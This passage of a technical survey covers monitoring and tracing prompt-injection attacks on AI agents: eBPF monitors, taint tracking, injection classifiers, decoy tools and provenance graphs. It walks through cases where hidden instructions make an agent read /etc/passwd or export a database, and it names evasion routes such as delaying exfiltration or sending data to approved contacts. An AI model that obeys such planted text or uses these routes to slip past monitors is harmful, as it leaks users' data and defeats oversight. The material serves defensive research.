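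Coarse timestamps cause a similar problem. In the support-ticket table, the shell call and the credential read are both recorded at 4 s, so the times don't show which came first.

### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine process descent, content and time in a monitor that requires no changes to the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The monitor works in three steps:

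1. Capture at the system boundary. One eBPF program reads the agent's messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption. Another records process starts, file opens and network connections, and keeps only those from the agent and its descendants.
2. Linking. The software builds the agent's process tree and looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 ms after a model response. It also compares filenames, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of later system calls.
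3. Review by a second model. The software gives the linked events to another language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

The first step captures the model's request and its effects on the machine, even if the agent's developer logged neither. It requires finding the encryption functions that the agent uses, and it does not capture what happens inside external services.

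Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs per task. Completion time rose by 3.4% for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. Bao and colleagues tested AgentSight on their own machine, with five runs of similar tasks, and measured increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The figures for individual tasks are probably quite noisy, since response times vary between runs. None of these figures includes the price of the second model.

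The first of the three case studies is an attack in which the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, reading `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Linux machine's accounts, and sending it to a collection server. AgentSight captured the path from the web page to the transfer and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated task.

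The other two cases are about performance. In one, a research agent repeatedly ran a web search with the wrong arguments. In the other, six coding agents hindered each other by competing for locked files, and AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging.

These cases show that the method can work, but the researchers report no rate of false or missed links. Their claim that the combined signals definitively establish cause is too strong, because a file read inside the time window and the process tree could still be routine work by the agent. The paper also gives no rule for handling signals that disagree. The second model reads the attacker's text too, so its score needs the same caution as any other model's judgement of a poisoned log.

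### Tracking files as well as processes

AgentSight's process tree would not include the script that cron started. A monitor can cover such cases by attaching a mark to the file that connects the two processes. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, published a system of this kind in September 2026. The agent starts with a mark, and four rules spread it:

- A process started by a marked process gets the mark.
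- A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps it after a rename.
- A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
- A parent process gets the mark when its marked child ends.

In mathematical form, let *x* be a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each process and file, where 1 means marked. Let *C* be a matrix with a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if the latest event carries influence from *i* to *j*. The new row is then

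*x*′ = *x* ∨ *xC*,

where ∨ means "or" and the multiplication also uses true-or-false values. An event can change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0, so marks can only spread.

In the researchers' test of Agent-Warden, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another process renamed it. A monitoring script outside the agent's process tree then read the file. Langfuse's trace contained only the events in the instrumented agent, while Agent-Warden linked that read to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the complete chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two processor types.

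Cui and colleagues measured the overhead on a synthetic workload that repeated process starts, file operations and renames 1,000 times. Average completion time across 90 rounds rose by 0.2% or 1.1% on an x86-64 machine, depending on the storage method, and by 3.5% on an ARM64 machine with either method. The extra processor time spent in the operating system was between 0.6% and 3.7%.

The 120 successful runs are good evidence that the rules work as written, but they don't measure false links, and the fourth rule makes some likely. In the test, the monitoring script used a short-lived child process to read the file. When the child ended, the script got the mark, and any file it wrote later would get it too, whatever the contents. The system can also miss links, because it doesn't follow network sockets or files that programs access through memory mapping. Marks disappear after a restart, or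 when the kernel drops its in-memory record of the file.

Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, so a mark can be traced to an agent but not to a particular instruction. AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop, adds the link to the instruction. It captures model traffic much as AgentSight does, numbers each independent prompt, and passes the number through processes, files and sockets. In the cron attack, it linked the attacker's connection to the request that had produced the script.

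Each new prompt gets a new number with a pointer to the old one, which limits how far each number spreads. The tracking raised completion time by 4.5% to 8.0%. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it creates false links or misses real ones.

### Joining the support-ticket records

Suppose the company has the minimum set of records, plus the filter and DNS logs. Suppose also that the hidden instruction names the storage bucket that will receive the database, and that the employee's request doesn't. The investigator can then join the records as follows:

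| Records to join | Shared key | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Filter score and ticket text | Trace identifier | Whether the filter received the identifier |
| Ticket text and shell call | Trace identifier, then the bucket's name in the command | Whether the name also came from another source in the prompt |
| Shell call and shell process | Container and process number | Whether the agent's software logged the process number |
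| Shell process and credential read | Process descent | Which credential was in the file |
| Credential read and identity lookup | Credential identifier | Whether other programs use the credential |
| Identity lookup and export | Credential identifier and source address | Whether programs behind the same address share the credential |
| Export and DNS query | Time | Whether any process in the container made the query |

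The link between a shell call and the process it starts is easy to lose because the agent's log has a tool-call identifier, the kernel's records have a process number, and neither normally has both. The agent's software should therefore write the process number into the tool-call record. Otherwise, the investigator has to match the two records by command text and time. This usually works inside a container that runs one command at a time, but it is unreliable if the agent runs ten similar commands at once.

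Linking the credential read to the cloud log requires a list of which credential the company put in which file, because the kernel event contains the file's path and the cloud log contains the credential's identifier. If only this container has that credential, the identity lookup two seconds later almost certainly used what the process had read. If a backup service has it too, the investigator also needs the record of the process's outgoing connection to the cloud provider at 6 s, and even then should check whether the backup was running.

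Likewise, the credential and the bucket's name connect the export at 40 s to the earlier events, so the time between it and the shell call hardly matters. The DNS query came only a second after the export, but its link to these events is much weaker. On many machines, one local service sends the DNS queries for every program, so even the process record may point to that service instead of the program that needed the lookup. The investigator should treat the query as only possibly related until a process or connection record ties it to the container.

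### How a time window produces false links

Suppose the agent had run directly on a shared host, without a container, and the investigator had only time to link the shell call to a file read. Other programs on the host read 40 files a second. These numbers are invented. If *r* is the rate of unrelated reads and *w* is the length of the window, the expected number of false candidates is

*rw* = 40 × 0.5 = 20

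for a 0.5 s window. For a 0.1 s window it is 40 × 0.1 = 4. If the real read is also in the 0.5 s window, a random choice has a 1 in 21 chance of finding it. The shorter window improves this to 1 in 5, but it misses the real read altogether if the program took 0.3 s to start.

Each additional link in an attack path multiplies the number of possible paths. If a path has three links and each has 20 false candidates beside the real one, there are 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 possible paths, of which one is right.

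Filtering by container removes every candidate from other containers without shortening the window. If 36 of the 40 reads a second come from other containers, 4 a second remain, which gives 2 false candidates in 0.5 s and 0.4 in 0.1 s. The agent's own container can still produce many reads. In King and colleagues' data, the median harmless session made 633 calls to open a file.

Keeping only reads by the shell command's descendant processes can remove many of the false candidates. Filtering by file path also helps. If one in a hundred unrelated reads involves a credential file, keeping only reads of credential files reduces the 20 false candidates on the shared host to an average of 0.2, even without a container.

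## Setting detectors at each layer and combining their alerts

Linking a session's records can show that an alert on a prompt and an alert on a cloud call concern the same session. How much this helps a defender depends on how accurate each detector is. A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. An item can be one text, one tool call or a whole session, so published rates are comparable only if they are based on the same kind of item.

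### Text classifiers on prompts and retrieved content

A text classifier learns from examples labelled as attacks or harmless text. It usually classifies a text by its wording and format alone, without access to the user's request.

The simplest text detectors match known phrases. In a test reported in *CAITLYN* (2026), they raised no false alarms but caught only 3.2% to 48.4% of attacks, depending on the collection.

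*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen trained classifiers on the outputs of simulated tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. To measure detection rates, Liu set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless items.

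Detection rates varied widely between collections. The classifier PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Prismor caught 72.2% in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs did best on both of these sets of agent tasks, catching 82.2% in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench.

Training data seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs whose instruction was in its training set and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs had trained on tool outputs with planted instructions. A company should therefore test a classifier on its own agent's tool outputs, and expect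 lower detection rates against attackers who adapt to it.

False alarms were more predictable, since a classifier that flagged too much in AgentDojo usually did the same in τ-bench. Tests on ordinary prose, however, predicted them poorly. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

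These errors add up over a session. If a detector flags each harmless output with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* outputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

AgentDojo has about 3.5 outputs per task, so a false-alarm rate of 30.1% per output should cause at least one false alarm in about 71% of tasks. Liu measured 69.1%. Even at a rate of 1% per output, a session with 20 outputs would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

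Many false alarms come from harmless instructions or discussions of security. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorted a sample of false alarms and found that 30% were technical instructions, 26% were discussions of security or platforms, and 20% contained words that also have an innocent meaning.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that attacks two production detectors confidently missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. The success rates were 39% to 44% for the confidently missed attacks and 37% to 46% for the caught ones.

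### Models that compare the agent's actions with the task

A second language model can judge whether a tool output or proposed action fits the user's request. In the support ticket example, it would compare "summarise this ticket" with a shell command that reads a credential file. The mismatch is clear even if the hidden instruction uses new wording.

Liu also tested two general-purpose models as judges. Liu gave each model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". At 1% false alarms, the judges caught 55% to 57% of the AgentDojo attacks and 54% to 78% of the τ-bench attacks, which was worse than the best classifiers.

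A judge's prompt probably also affects which attacks it catches. Liu asked about actions, and one judge caught 61% to 69% of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that altered the answer to the user's own question. Liu did not try other prompts, so it is unknown how much a different one would help.

A strict comparison with the task also blocks some legitimate work. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports that Task Shield let only 2.07% of attacks through but blocked about 30% of legitimate requests. The comparison is easiest when the request is narrow. It is harder with a broad request such as "fix the deployment", which may require the agent to read credentials and change cloud settings.

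### Rules on tool order and arguments

An argument rule checks a single tool call, for example by testing whether an email's recipient is on an approved list. An order rule looks for a pattern across the session. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes one such pattern, a "toxic flow" from attacker-controlled instructions to sensitive data and then to a channel that can send the data out.

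Software can detect this by keeping two markers per session, setting the first when the agent reads outside content and the second when it then reads sensitive data. A rule raises an alert if the agent sends something out while both are set. This rule would catch the support-ticket attack at the export, but it would also flag an agent that reads a customer's email, looks up the account and replies. The rule therefore also needs to check the outgoing call's arguments, such as whether the data is going to the customer it belongs to.

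Statistical models can handle less fixed sequences. *ChainWatch* combines its detection rules with a hidden Markov model, which treats the attack stage as a hidden variable that affects the probability of each type of tool call, and estimates the most likely stages from the sequence of calls. Its demonstration covers five scenarios from the security literature, too few to establish a false-alarm rate. *MCPShield* (2026) instead represents a session as a graph, with tool calls as nodes and order or data flow as edges, and trains a classifier on the graph and the calls' arguments and responses.

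Tool calls may be easier to classify than the text that precedes them. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* found that the later stages of an attack were easier for a classifier to learn once a tool call had occurred. But in its sample for predicting full success, half of the errors were near misses, meaning sessions with suspicious signs in which the attack stopped before the end.

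Rules can also check a tool call before it runs. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) combined a prompt filter with a check that allows a call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the two layers stopped every malicious action in a test of 169 attack cases. They also interrupted 1.00% of 899 harmless tool calls, or about nine. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls per session would be interrupted in about 39% of sessions, if the interruptions were independent. The researchers had tailored the defence to their test, so it would probably do worse elsewhere.

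### Baselines for API and identity use

A baseline describes what an account normally does, such as which operations it calls, from which addresses, at what times and how often. The detector then scores how unusual a new event is. For a count, a common score is

*z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*,

where *x* is today's count, *m* the usual average and *s* the standard deviation. If a support agent's account normally makes 20 database reads an hour with a standard deviation of 5, then 50 reads gives a *z* of 6. For an operation that the account has never used, the first occurrence can itself be the alert.

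In the support-ticket attack, the export would stand out if the credential belonged to an account that had never exported a database. If the nightly backup used the same account, exports would already be part of the baseline, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity. But a new agent has no baseline, and changing an agent's model, instructions or tools can immediately make its old one useless.

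Unusual behaviour is also often harmless. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) tested a simple behavioural check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and abnormal message lengths. It caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations but also flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones, exactly those in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. The check did not use the content of the messages, so it could not distinguish legitimate repetition from hostile probing.

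### Host rules

A host rule is a condition on operating-system events. For example, it may raise an alert when a process reads a credential file and then sends data to an unfamiliar address. Such a rule could catch the tampered MCP package.

Detection rules written for ordinary servers are likely to fit agents badly. A new shell on a web server often indicates an intrusion, but a coding agent may start dozens in an hour. The harmless sessions that King and colleagues recorded also started new processes, searched the file system and sometimes contacted outside servers, so a rule on any one of these would flag ordinary work. Rules written for each agent's container, based on what that agent needs, would work better. A support agent that only reads tickets doesn't need to start a compiler or open a cloud credential, so either event is worth an alert.

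### FlowGuard: testing MCP servers before use

A defender can also look for dangerous tools before an agent uses them. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes MCP-Scan, which inspects configurations and tool descriptions for hidden instructions and other warning signs. A scanner that only examines text can flag harmless material, such as a placeholder that resembles a password.

An, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, deal with this by running the tools. Their scanner works in five steps:

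1. It analyses the meaning of the server's material to decide which risks to investigate.
2. It gathers information about the server to narrow down the test inputs.
3. It generates test calls that match each tool's required input format.
4. It judges the evidence from running them. For instance, a suspected command injection needs evidence from the tool's execution.
5. It uses the history of earlier tests to refine later ones.

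FlowGuard still relies on analyzing the meaning of tool descriptions and returned content to detect risks, because a hostile instruction there can do harm without running any code on the server.

The researchers tested FlowGuard on 1,880 executable MCP cases in five categories of vulnerability. They report an F1 score of 0.879 for command injection and 0.942 for file-system access. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

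F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The scanner was up to 2.23 times as fast as existing scanners that also run the tools. It reported 523 findings across 326 real servers.

These scores suggest that running the tools works well for the two categories, but F1 depends on the mix of safe and vulnerable cases in the test, so it can't be converted into a number of false alarms per day. A finding is also evidence of a weakness in a server, not of an attack in progress. In live monitoring, a defender could give more weight to alerts involving servers with unresolved findings.

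### Decoys and AgentShield

A decoy is a fake tool, credential or file that no honest run should use. AgentShield, which Rassul and Rashid published in May 2026, adds decoys to an agent and checks each tool call before it runs. It has three layers:

- Three fake tools appear in the agent's tool list, with obviously suspicious names such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`. A call to one returns only an error.
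- Five fake secrets, including an API key and an administrator password, sit in the agent's environment. A monitor searches outgoing tool calls for them.
- A list of approved values limits where the agent can send money or email and which web addresses it can use.

The third layer is an argument rule rather than a decoy. The researchers ran 512 attacks on each model, 128 in each of AgentDojo's four simulated environments.

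| Model | Runs with an alarm | Obeyed attacks that raised an alarm | Times a fake tool triggered | Times the approved list triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 117 of 129 (90.7%) | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 125 of 125 (100%) | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | 8 | 106 |

The two percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of all attempts, including those the model ignored, which usually leave no suspicious tool call to detect. The second is a share of only the attacks the agent obeyed. For GPT-4o-mini, 35.6% of 512 runs is about 182 alarms, of which 117 came from obeyed attacks. In the other 65 or so, the agent triggered a check although the attack did not count as successful. The agent obeyed the attack in only 12 of the 330 runs without an alarm.

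The second rate is more relevant to detecting compromised agents, but the paper's figures for it conflict. The counts of 129 and 125 attacks that the agents obeyed are about a quarter of each model's runs. Elsewhere, also over 512 runs, the paper gives success rates without a defence of 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini, or about 51 attacks, and 0.0% for GPT-5-mini. Perhaps the larger counts include attacks that the agent only partly carried out. The rates of 90.7% and 100% are provisional until somebody resolves the difference.

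The approved list also triggered much more often than the fake tools on every model, so the results reflect well-chosen limits on arguments more than deception. The fake credentials triggered in separate attacks that tried to steal credentials, but not in the standard tests, where agents had no reason to browse files.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran AgentDojo's 97 normal tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini. None of the 485 runs raised an alarm. If the runs were independent, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval would be a false-alarm rate of 0.79%, which is still 79 alarms in 10,000 sessions. Repeats of the same task are not really independent, however, and counting each task only once raises the upper limit to 3.8%. In a real company, the approved list would also cause a false alarm whenever an employee legitimately paid a new supplier, unless somebody kept the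 list up to date.

Rassul and Rashid then tried 48 attacks designed to avoid the checks, in three languages with three repeats. All 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini raised an alarm, and none succeeded on GPT-5-mini. Five of the 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 evaded detection, as did two of the 24 on DeepSeek-V3. Llama sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, so the exact-match check missed them, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials into a password field that nobody had configured the system to check.

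An attacker can avoid all three layers by having the agent use an ordinary tool to send stolen data to an approved contact. More capable models may also learn to avoid fake tools with obvious names, though agents in these tests called them 87 times even when the injected text warned about the trap.

For the support agent, the company could put a decoy cloud credential beside the real one and raise an alert if the decoy appears in the cloud audit log. A program that scans files might read the decoy, but no legitimate program should try to log in with it.

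### Combining alerts

A defender with two detectors can raise an alert when either one triggers, which catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Requiring both to trigger has the opposite effect. With more than two detectors, a majority vote is a compromise. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, notes that majority voting reduces both coverage and the risk of false alarms. A weighted score accounts for how strong each signal is.

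Suppose a company has 10,000 agent sessions in a day, of which 10 are attacks. Detector one catches 70% of attacks and detector two catches 80%, and each flags 2% of harmless sessions. These numbers are invented. If the detectors make their errors independently, "either" misses an attack only when both miss it:

10 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 9.4 attacks caught.

On the 9,990 harmless sessions, it raises

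9,990 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 396 false alarms.

"Both" catches 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6 attacks, with 9,990 × 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 4 false alarms.

| Rule | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector one alone | 7.0 | 200 | 3.4% |
| Detector two alone | 8.0 | 200 | 3.8% |
| Either | 9.4 | 396 | 2.3% |
| Both | 5.6 | 4 | 58% |

Most alerts under the first three rules are false because harmless sessions outnumber attacks by 999 to 1 (the base-rate problem). If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the "either" rule's false alarms takes about 66 hours every day.

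### When detectors make the same mistakes

The arithmetic above depends heavily on the detectors being independent. Suppose detector two catches 80% of the attacks that detector one catches, but only 30% of the three that it misses. The "either" rule then catches 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 attacks instead of 9.4. Detector two's overall detection rate falls to 65%, but a company that tested it only on attacks detector one had caught would overestimate it at 80%.

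Shared false alarms weaken the "both" rule even more. If half of the harmless sessions that trigger detector one also trigger detector two, the rule raises about 100 false alarms instead of 4. An agent running an authorised security test could easily trigger both detectors, because its text and actions resemble an attack.

*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compared several detectors of prompt injection on the same samples and found that their errors were concentrated on similar cases but were not identical. Gosmar and Dahl measured how shared errors affect combined detectors, using 500 hostile and 500 harmless synthetic messages between agents. They combined four text rules, the behavioural check and a language model that inspected each message.

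| Rule | Gemma 4 12B: attacks caught | Gemma 4 12B: false alarms | Qwen3 8B: attacks caught | Qwen3 8B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any of the three detectors | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Both text rules and model | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

In the cascade, two precise text rules could raise an alert on their own, and the language model decided every other case.

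Adding the text rules and the behavioural check to Gemma caught no further attacks and created 27 more false alarms. Gemma had already caught all 130 attacks that the text rules caught. If the detectors' errors had been independent, alerting when either detector fired would have given about 440 detections, and alerting only when both fired would have given six false alarms. The researchers measured 419 detections and 23 false alarms. Qwen missed more attacks than Gemma, so the other detectors were able to catch some that it missed.

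Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made many of the harmless messages confusing, so the false-alarm rates may be higher than in normal traffic. The comparison still suggests that a second detector is most useful when it uses different evidence from the first. A prompt classifier and a cloud baseline are more likely to complement each other than two prompt classifiers are, though an authorised security test can cause false alarms in both.

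Adjusting a detector's threshold can sometimes improve detection more than adding another detector. Gosmar and Dahl adjusted Qwen's threshold using half of the messages and tested it on the rest. Qwen's detection rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while its false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score can use a signal that is too weak to raise an alert by itself. One way to calculate it starts with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a signal is in attacks than in harmless sessions. If the signals are independent, the odds of an attack are

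prior odds × ratio one × ratio two.

In the invented day, the prior odds of an attack are 10 to 9,990. Suppose an export to new storage is 50 times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions, and a filter score around 0.41 is 10 times as common. The export alone raises the probability of an attack to about 5%. Adding the filter score raises it to 33%, even though the score was well below the alert threshold of 0.80. The company can make this calculation only if it keeps scores that didn't raise an alert and can link them to the export.

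If two signals usually occur together, multiplying their ratios counts much of the same evidence twice. A company can instead fit the weights jointly to past sessions with known outcomes, but it may have very few confirmed attacks to learn from. Fitted weights also don't always help. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ways to combine signals for jailbreak detection on a different type of language model. Fitting the weights roughly doubled the detection rate for one group of attacks but lowered it from 75.3% to 69.0% for another.

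Detectors can also share information before they produce a verdict. *CAITLYN* merged the knowledge from several detectors into two model calls, which reduced the false alarm rate from 6.8% to 3.2% and lowered detection rates by at most 2.2 percentage points. Each inspection took about five seconds and cost a tenth of a cent. The cost is low for checking sessions afterward, but the delay is long if an agent has to wait for approval of each tool call.

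### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published a review of alerts from its own internal agent sessions. Its detector analyses the sequence of requests, tool calls and results, mainly to find people who use agents for unauthorised cyber activity. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions:

- 21 were confirmed detections.
- 2 were candidate detections.
- 26 needed more context.
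- 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

Only 3.4% of the flagged sessions were confirmed. Counting every candidate and unresolved case as real would raise the share to 8.0%. This is close to the invented day's result for a single detector, but partly by luck, since Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions. The company says the figures don't measure the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sample and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The review also can't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

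Most of the authorised sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and telemetry analysis. Neither the technique nor the detector's confidence reliably distinguished them from the confirmed cases. Reviewers had to examine the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome to determine who had started the activity, whether it stayed within that person's authority, and whether it had any serious effect. Some confirmed cases were blocked attempts, so a harmless outcome did not rule out an attack.

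An alert on the support-ticket session should include the employee's request, the account's owner, the export's destination, and any approval for the export. The employee asked only for a summary, and nobody had approved sending the database to that storage bucket. A nightly backup could make the same cloud call, but it would have a schedule, an owner and an approved destination.

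## Reconstructing the attack path

Suppose an alert on the export has led an analyst to the support agent's session. The analyst has to find out what caused the export and what else the same cause affected. Investigators of ordinary intrusions do this with a provenance graph, whose nodes include processes, files and network addresses. Each edge represents a recorded, timestamped event and points in the direction influence could flow. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, because the file's contents may affect what the process does next.

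*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) describes BackTracker, an early tool of this kind, built because administrators were analysing intrusions largely by hand. An analyst gave BackTracker one suspicious item, such as a file, and it found the files and processes that could have affected that item and drew the chains of events as a graph. King and Chen tested it on real attacks against honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers, and each time it highlighted the attacker's entry point. However, the graph showed only possible causes, so the analyst still had to decide which were real.

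### Tracing backward and forward

Backward tracing starts from the harm and goes through the events from latest to earliest:

1. Mark the harm.
2. Go back one event. If it leads into a marked node, mark the node it came from.
3. Repeat until the trail reaches an input from outside or the records run out.

Working backward in time rules out events that happened too late to be causes. If another program changes the credential file at 10 s, the change cannot have affected a read at 4 s. The method skips the change because it doesn't mark the file until it gets back to the read.

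In forward tracing, the analyst marks a suspect input and goes through the events from earliest to latest. Whenever an event leads from a marked node to another node, the analyst marks that node too. This finds everything the input could have affected, including damage that raised no alert.

An attack path has to appear in both traces. Let *f*(*v*) be the earliest time at which the suspect input could have reached a node *v*, and *b*(*v*) the latest time at which *v* could have influenced the harm. The node can be on the path only if

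*f*(*v*) ≤ *b*(*v*).

In the support ticket example, tracing backward from the export at 40 s leads to a process, a credential file, the shell call and the model's prompt. The prompt contains the employee's request, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the ticket. Tracing forward from the ticket leads to the shell call, the export and the summary that the agent wrote for the employee. Keeping only the events that appear in both traces removes the summary, which had no effect on the export. The DNS query at 41 s came after the export, so only the forward trace can include it.

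### Too many dependencies

Both traces can quickly become too large to use, because every step multiplies the number of possible chains. Investigators call this dependency explosion. The usual cause is a long-running process. If a program reads 1,000 files and then writes one, the graph has to include all 1,000 as possible influences on the file it wrote.

According to *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single computer can produce terabytes of logs a day, and attack events make up less than 0.001% of them.

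### The uncertain edge at the model

An agent adds new kinds of node to the graph: prompts, messages, tool descriptions, tool calls and their results. Most of the new edges are straightforward, such as the software sending text to the model, the model returning a tool call, or the call starting a process.

No log records which part of the prompt determined the model's response, so the graph needs an edge from every item in the prompt to the response. If each step adds one item to the prompt, the graph has 5,050 of these edges after 100 steps. A forward trace from the ticket reaches every later tool call, including those that the employee's request fully explains.

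Text in an agent's context did not necessarily cause its next action. The agent may have ignored the ticket's instruction and run the shell command for some other reason. Automated tools can also misclassify exposure as cause. AScope, a system described below, raised many false alarms on AgentDojo sessions in which an injection had reached the agent but failed.

A rare string that appears in both the ticket and the command, such as the storage bucket's name, is good evidence for the edge. An investigator who has the full prompt can also rerun the model with and without the ticket, using fake tools to prevent harm. If the shell call appeared in, say, 17 of 20 runs with the ticket and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the ticket led to the call. The test requires the same model version and settings as the original run, and the provider may have withdrawn that version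 before anyone investigates.

### How AScope builds and scores a path

Cai and colleagues developed AScope, which builds a graph covering the application and kernel layers. It scores paths through the graph and uses a language model to review the most suspicious ones.

AScope first collects messages between agents and tool activity from the application's logs, and process, file and network events from the operating system. It matches the two sets by time and gives each item the same identifier in both. Every event has the form

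*e* = (*l*, *s*, *r*, *o*, *t*),

where *l* is the layer that recorded it, *s* is whatever acted, *r* is the type of action, *o* is the thing acted on and *t* is the time. The nodes are agents, processes, files and network addresses. A prompt or ticket has no node of its own, so AScope attaches information from the text to events instead.

Next, a language model extracts sensitive items from the text of each event, using a fixed list of five categories: personal details, credentials, system information, code and financial data. With Gemini-3.6 Flash, the list raised precision from 42.6% to 72.5% but lowered recall from 72.1% to 54.4%, so AScope missed nearly half of the sensitive items.

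Each extracted item *y* gets a sensitivity score

*s*(*y*) = *b*(*c*, *sc*) + Σₖ *δ*ₖ*I*ₖ(*y*).

Here *b*(*c*, *sc*) is the base risk for the item's category *c* and subcategory *sc*. *I*ₖ(*y*) is 1 if warning sign *k* appears near the item and 0 otherwise, and *δ*ₖ is the risk the sign adds. The signs are a pattern typical of secrets, a random-looking string, a sensitive file path and an outside destination. Cai and colleagues set the base risks by rating sample records by hand and averaging the ratings. Passwords got 0.96, keys 0.93, contact details 0.68 and network settings 0.57.

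The items determine the risk of the event *e*:

*w*(*e*) = (Σ *s*(*y*)) × *α*ᵣ × (1 + *βU*).

The sum covers all the items in the event, and *α*ᵣ is the weight for the type of action *r*. *U* is 1 if the destination is not on the trusted list and 0 if it is, and *β* sets how much an untrusted destination adds. Messages between agents have a weight of 0.31, process starts 0.57, network transfers 0.78 and file accesses 0.79. Reading a key from a file therefore has a risk of 0.93 × 0.79 ≈ 0.73, before any warning signs are counted. If the model misses the only sensitive item in an event, the sum is empty and the event's calculated risk is zero.

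AScope then adds up the risks along a path of *m* events:

Score = Σᵢ *γ*^(*t*ₘ − *t*ᵢ) × *w*(*e*ᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *m*.

*e*ᵢ is the *i*th event, *t*ᵢ is its time and *t*ₘ is the time of the last event. The decay *γ* is greater than 0 and at most 1. If *γ* is below 1, the earlier an event happened, the less it counts.

### The score of the support-ticket path

In this example, the ticket has a risk of 0.4, the credential read 3, the identity lookup 2 and the export 5, with a decay of 0.98 per second. These values are illustrative, and the larger ones are well above AScope's base values. The example omits the shell call to keep the sum short.

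| Event | Risk | Seconds before the export | Decay factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 0.4 | 39 | 0.455 | 0.18 |
| Credential read | 3 | 36 | 0.483 | 1.45 |
| Identity lookup | 2 | 34 | 0.503 | 1.01 |
| Export | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Whole path | | | | 7.64 |

The path scores about 7.6. If the attacker's program waits an hour before the export, the first three contributions fall to nearly zero and the score drops to about 5.0, which is what the export would score alone. The path then scores no higher than a backup with the same risk, even though it includes credential theft.

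With a decay of 0.98 per second, an event loses half its weight in about 34 seconds. Cai and colleagues don't report the decay they used, so it is unclear how strongly AScope discounts slow attacks in practice. A decay of 0.9999 per second would give the delayed path a score of about 8.8, but old, unrelated events would also keep most of their weight.

Another option is to apply the decay per step along the path instead of per second. At 0.98 per step, the score is about 10.2 however long the attacker waits. The attacker could respond by adding harmless steps, though this would take more effort than waiting. Adding up risks also has the drawback that a long path of mildly risky events can outrank a short path with one serious theft.

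### The three policy checks

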